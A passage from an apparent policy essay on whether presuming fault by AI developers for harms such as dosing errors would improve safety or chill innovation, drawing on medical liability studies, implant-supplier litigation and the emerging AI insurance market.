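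They could still be right about AI. In the delivery room, the hospital had the money and the doctor made many of the important decisions, so limiting the hospital's liability put more pressure on the doctor. An AI developer often has the money and is also the only party that can retrain the model. Limiting its liability could take pressure off the party best able to fix the problem.

Developers may also respond more strongly than doctors do. A doctor has to take care with each patient, and Currie and MacLeod note that insurance covers most of the financial risk, at premiums that don't depend on the individual doctor's record. A developer can fix a decimal error once for every user, and leaving it unfixed could lead to thousands of claims. But medicine has an established standard of care and experts who can apply it. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that AI fits traditional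 liability law better than many scholars assume. If so, the economic reasoning about doctors should also apply to developers, but we have no reason to expect the same percentages.

### Measuring safety without relying on paperwork

Comparing states, as the medical studies did, would be difficult for AI because a large developer usually sells the same model in all of them. Researchers could instead compare uses. If a legislature presumed fault only for medical uses, researchers could test each new model on secret sets of dose and tax calculations, before and after the law took effect. If dosing errors fell faster than tax errors, that would suggest the presumption was working, especially if the gap was wider among developers that sell to health firms. Developers couldn't improve these scores by writing better reports. If they spent more on compliance documents and their dosing scores stayed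 the same, they would have added paperwork without making dosing safer.

Researchers could also measure how likely a developer is to have to pay. They could write case files for invented developers, some careful and some careless, with good or poor documents, and ask retired judges to decide them under each rule. The most useful figure would be how often careless developers with excellent documents still lost. Two hundred verdicts on such developers would be enough to distinguish a rate of 20 percent, at which the developer in the example buys paperwork, from 33 percent, at which real care becomes cheaper.

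## Whether a presumption would slow innovation

A developer can respond to liability by making its model safer, but it can also stop selling the model for a risky use or never launch it. Its choice depends on how much it earns from that use and on whether taking care protects it in court.

### When a careful developer leaves the market

The $3 million safeguard discussed earlier cuts the expected harm from dosing errors from $10 million to $4 million. Suppose the developer earns $5 million from medical use before paying for the safeguard or any damages, and patients, clinics and other businesses gain another $6 million that it can't charge for. If the developer uses the safeguard, society gains a net $4 million, which is the $11 million in benefits minus $3 million for the safeguard and $4 million in remaining harm.

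The chances of paying damages are the same as before.

| Rule | Careful developer keeps | Careless developer keeps | What the developer does | Society gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | $1.8 million | $2.5 million | Stays and is careless | $1 million |
| Presumption that careful developers can usually rebut | $1.2 million | −$3 million | Stays and takes care | $4 million |
| Presumption that care doesn't help to rebut | −$1.2 million | −$3 million | Withdraws | $0 |
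| Strict liability, with every victim compensated | −$2 million | −$5 million | Withdraws | $0 |

In the table, the presumption produces the best result if careful developers can rebut it, and a worse result than the ordinary rule if they can't. A careful developer has $2 million left after buying the safeguard, so it leaves the market if it has more than a 50 percent chance of paying for the remaining $4 million of harm. Legal costs matter too, since three trials at $400,000 each would use up the $1.2 million it keeps in the second row.

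The result also depends on the $6 million that others gain. If the developer could charge for $2 million of that gain, it would keep offering the medical use even under a presumption it couldn't rebut. If others gained only $1 million, the medical use would leave society $1 million worse off even with the safeguard, and the developer should withdraw.

### Studies of liability and research

The classic study, *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993) by Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore, compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s and found that liability was associated with more research, up to a point. Average liability costs increased research intensity by 15 percent, but very high costs reduced it.

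Companies that do a lot of research may also sell riskier products and pay more for insurance, which would produce the same pattern. Viscusi (2012), in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, concedes that "sorting out causality remains difficult" and doubts that all the extra products were worth their cost. He also notes that liability costs are higher relative to sales in industries where technology changes quickly. He suspects that courts dislike novelty, but the reason may instead be that new products injure more people at first.

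*Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2016), a study of doctors, has a stronger design. It examined American states that capped damages for pain and suffering between 1985 and 2005. Patents on medical instruments fell by about 14 percent where a cap applied, mostly after five years, while patents on non-medical measuring instruments didn't change. Galasso and Luo explain that doctors buy some devices mainly to avoid lawsuits, and buy fewer of them when lawsuits cost less. Consistent with this explanation, the fall was large in surgery and orthopedics, where patients often sue, and small in dentistry.

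The doctors in that study used the devices, so its findings apply more to the clinic than to the developer. A clinic that has to pay for overdoses has a reason to prefer an assistant with a dose limit. That supports keeping clinics liable alongside the developer, whatever the law presumes about the developer.

Lawsuits against manufacturers themselves have a mixed effect. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. Mass litigation over a type of device lasted about seven years on average. During that time, the company being sued was about 40 percent less likely to seek approval for a new device of that type, and rivals selling the same type slowed down about half as much. Launches recovered soon after the litigation ended, and neither launches of other product types nor patenting fell.

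The companies also filed more safety-related patents during litigation, and serious injuries and deaths made up a smaller share of the problems reported with their later devices. That smaller share is only suggestive without figures on how many patients used each device. Still, the companies appear to have delayed launches and shifted their research towards safety, which is much less worrying than a general decline in innovation.

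Part of the delay seems to come from the law. Galasso and Luo note that a redesign can serve as evidence that the old design was defective, so lawyers tell companies to be careful about redesigning during a lawsuit. An AI developer would go through many generations of models in seven years. If the developer put off fixing a decimal error for fear of appearing to admit fault, patients would keep receiving the wrong doses.

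Demand for safety can also increase the number of new products. After news reports in late 2009 that CT scanners had exposed patients to too much radiation, companies developed more technology to reduce radiation and launched more products, according to *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*. However, the companies were responding to customers' fears, and the liability rules had not changed.

### The implant makers that lost their suppliers

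The best evidence that liability can stop innovation comes from DuPont, which won its lawsuits over jaw implants. Vitek was the leading American maker of the implants until they began to break up inside patients, and it went bankrupt in 1990. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) reports that patients then filed 651 lawsuits against DuPont, which had supplied the polymer. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but this took ten years and cost more than $40 million. Its total revenue from the implants was a few thousand dollars, since each contained only about five cents' worth of its polymer.

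DuPont stopped selling materials to makers of permanent implants, and other large suppliers did the same. In an industry survey, about 60 percent of suppliers were unwilling to supply implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many of the rest demanded that customers cover any liability and prove they had the insurance to do it.

Galasso and Luo compared patents on implants with patents on other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, which had caused most of the lawsuits. After 1990 implant patenting fell by 36 percent relative to other devices, and valuable patents fell along with trivial ones. American companies' patenting also fell relative to that of foreign companies, which could more easily buy from suppliers outside the United States. This suggests the shortage of materials was an important cause. Polymer research didn't suffer, even at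 DuPont, because implants were a small part of the polymer business.

Innovation did shrink in this case. Galasso and Luo estimate that the loss of devices that were never developed cost at least $4.1 billion a year, but they don't subtract all the benefits of having fewer faulty implants.

G. D. Searle stopped selling the Copper-7, a contraceptive device, after a similar calculation. According to Econlib, the company had spent $1.5 million in one year successfully defending four lawsuits over a product with annual sales of only $11 million.

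DuPont and Searle left their markets because defending lawsuits was too expensive, even when they won. A presumption of fault could make that problem worse, because weak cases would be harder to end early. Judges would need a quick way to dismiss claims when the developer's test records clearly show that it took care.

In 1998, Congress gave implant suppliers a similar protection, which lets a supplier get out of a lawsuit early if it took no part in designing or making the implant and its material wasn't defective. Four or five years later, implant patenting had returned to its earlier level relative to patenting of other devices. Galasso and Luo treat this as only suggestive evidence that the law caused the recovery, because manufacturers had also been finding new materials and offering suppliers better protection.

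### Which AI companies would be most affected

Galasso and Luo mention that the same thing could happen in AI. They expect a supplier to withdraw when it sells a general-purpose input to many industries, when harm is hard to predict, and when its customers are small firms that may go bankrupt. A developer that sells model access to the software firm in the dosing case fits this description well. It might forbid medical dosing and enforce the ban, though it would keep making models. The software firm would then lose out, as would patients who might have benefited from tools that nobody built.

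The comparison has limits. DuPont earned almost nothing from jaw implants, while a developer may earn millions from health care and can charge more for medical use. The polymer also did nothing by itself, whereas the model may have produced the wrong dose. A copy of the 1998 law wouldn't protect a developer whose model misplaced the decimal point, because the model would be the defective component. It would protect a company that supplied an accurate drug database, which seems right.

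Small developers would find it harder to pay for the evidence needed to rebut the presumption. If the tests and records cost $2 million a year whatever the company's size, they would take 0.2 percent of revenue for a developer with annual sales of $1 billion and 20 percent for one with sales of $10 million. The implant study offers some support for this concern. Companies of every size patented less, but the six largest were less affected, perhaps because they could afford the guarantees that suppliers wanted.

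Compliance costs favour large developers, but the threat of damages is greater for them, because bankruptcy limits a small developer's losses to what it owns and lawyers prefer to sue companies that can pay. For small companies that intend to stay in business, I expect the disadvantage in compliance costs to outweigh the lower exposure to damages. I expect the reverse for those with little to lose.

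Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can't see how people use the model, keep logs of its answers or correct copies that others have downloaded. If a court expected the same monitoring as for a hosted model, these developers could almost never rebut the presumption. It would be fairer for the court to judge them on what they did before release: how they tested the model, what they warned about, and whether they considered how easily users could remove its safeguards. The company that runs the model has the logs, so it should have to explain what happened after release.

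A complete exemption for open-weight models would go too far because it would give a developer with an unsafe model a reason to publish the weights.

### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

Insurance could turn an unpredictable loss into a regular expense, but insurers have been excluding AI from ordinary policies. Older policies often don't mention AI and may cover it by default. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that since January 2026 a standard form has let American insurers exclude generative AI from general liability cover. Several insurers have filed their own exclusions, and state regulators have approved more than 80 percent of such forms. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported in November that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most brokers' clients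 hadn't checked theirs.

Some in the insurance industry think AI exclusions have gone too far. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

A small market for AI insurance has appeared. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 products that expressly cover some AI losses. Armilla launched a liability policy in April 2025 and raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million and links its cover to a safety audit. The list is based on insurers' public statements, so it doesn't show which claims they would pay. Trout and colleagues describe the new policies as expensive,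 in short supply and often narrow.

These limits would easily cover one overdose costing $1,000,000, but not a flaw that injured patients at thousands of clinics at once. Three developers supply more than 80 percent of the models that businesses pay to access, so one faulty model could lead to claims against many insured companies. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers this combined risk. Even the largest developers may be unable to buy enough cover. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic warned investors that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can pay.

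Insurers also have little experience to base prices on. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, reports on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which businesses that deploy AI barely appear. Uncertainty about pricing could drive out a careful developer even under a favorable legal rule. The developer in the example expects to pay $800,000 in damages under the rebuttable presumption. If an insurer charged $1.2 million to cover that, the developer would still make $800,000, but at $2 million it would make nothing.

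### Whether deployers are holding back

Allen (2026) argues in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that a lack of insurance could discourage businesses from using AI. That is plausible for a small clinic, but there is little evidence for it. Trout and colleagues cite one survey in which about 60 percent of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because they worried about errors and malfunctions, and another in which more than 90 percent wanted insurance for AI.

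Neither figure separates the effect of liability from other concerns. A clinic would worry about wrong doses even if nobody could sue, and a business that wants insurance may not be willing to pay for it. Business spending on the most advanced AI grew by more than 300 percent in 2025, so it was still growing very fast despite any slowdown. Three of the report's contributors, including its lead author, work for AIUC, which would benefit from a larger insurance market.

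A presumption against developers might even encourage clinics to adopt AI, because an injured patient would have another solvent company to collect from. But if developers responded with contracts that made their customers cover the damages, clinics and software firms would have more reason to avoid using AI.

### Ways to limit the burden

Legislators could exempt small developers. In the example, though, an exempt developer would face the ordinary rule and stay careless, so society would gain $1 million instead of $4 million. A small developer's model can injure as many people as a large one's, and the small developer is less likely to be able to pay them. Publicly funded tests would help small developers without removing their reason to take care.

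Legislators could also cap damages. Suppose a cap halves what the developer pays, and being careful doesn't help it rebut the presumption. A careful developer would then keep $400,000 and a careless one $1 million. The cap would keep the developer in the market but make carelessness more profitable. If careful developers could usually rebut the presumption, care would still be more profitable under the same cap, but the developer would have stayed in the market without the cap. The fall in medical patents after states capped damages is another reason to doubt that a cap would help innovation, although those caps protected doctors.

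A third option is to protect developers whose models pass an approved safety review. Medical devices offer a precedent. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that devices passing the strictest federal review were exempt from many state-law claims. Galasso and Luo's litigation study found that lawsuits over these devices then fell relative to those over other high-risk devices, and that the link between lawsuits and fewer launches disappeared for the exempt devices.

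The objection is that a review can miss the danger. Federal regulators approved Vitek's jaw implant in 1983 after expert panels looked at scientific reports and trial results. AI has no comparable regulator, and its private standards vary a lot. As Trout and colleagues explain, ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, requires reliability testing but sets no pass mark, and its publisher will probably revise it only about every five years. AIUC's standard sets pass marks and changes every quarter, but AIUC also sells insurance to the businesses it certifies.

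Certification should therefore give developers less protection than the RISE Act, which would grant them immunity in return for disclosure. Certification could just return the burden of proof to the patient, who could still win by proving that the developer was careless. The protection should end when the developer changes the model substantially or learns of a serious fault.

### Evidence that would settle the question

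Insurance prices could provide the earliest evidence of whether a presumption would slow innovation. If one state adopted a presumption, researchers could compare what insurers charged similar AI companies there and elsewhere. Trout and colleagues want regulators to make insurers report their AI premiums and losses separately, which would make this comparison much easier. A small increase in premiums would suggest that insurers expected careful developers to rebut the presumption.

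Researchers should also count the products companies launch and withdraw, and the uses they forbid. If only developers facing lawsuits delayed medical products, while safety research grew, the effect would resemble that of the device litigation. If developers that nobody had sued began to ban medical use, and small health-software firms couldn't find a model to build on, it would resemble the implant shortage. Researchers would need separate counts for companies of different sizes and for those that publish their models' weights.

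The benefit that developers can't charge for is the hardest figure to obtain. Hospitals could estimate part of it by introducing dosing assistants in randomly chosen wards and comparing injuries, recovery and staff time with the other wards. Without that figure, researchers can't tell from a count of withdrawn products whether patients are worse off.
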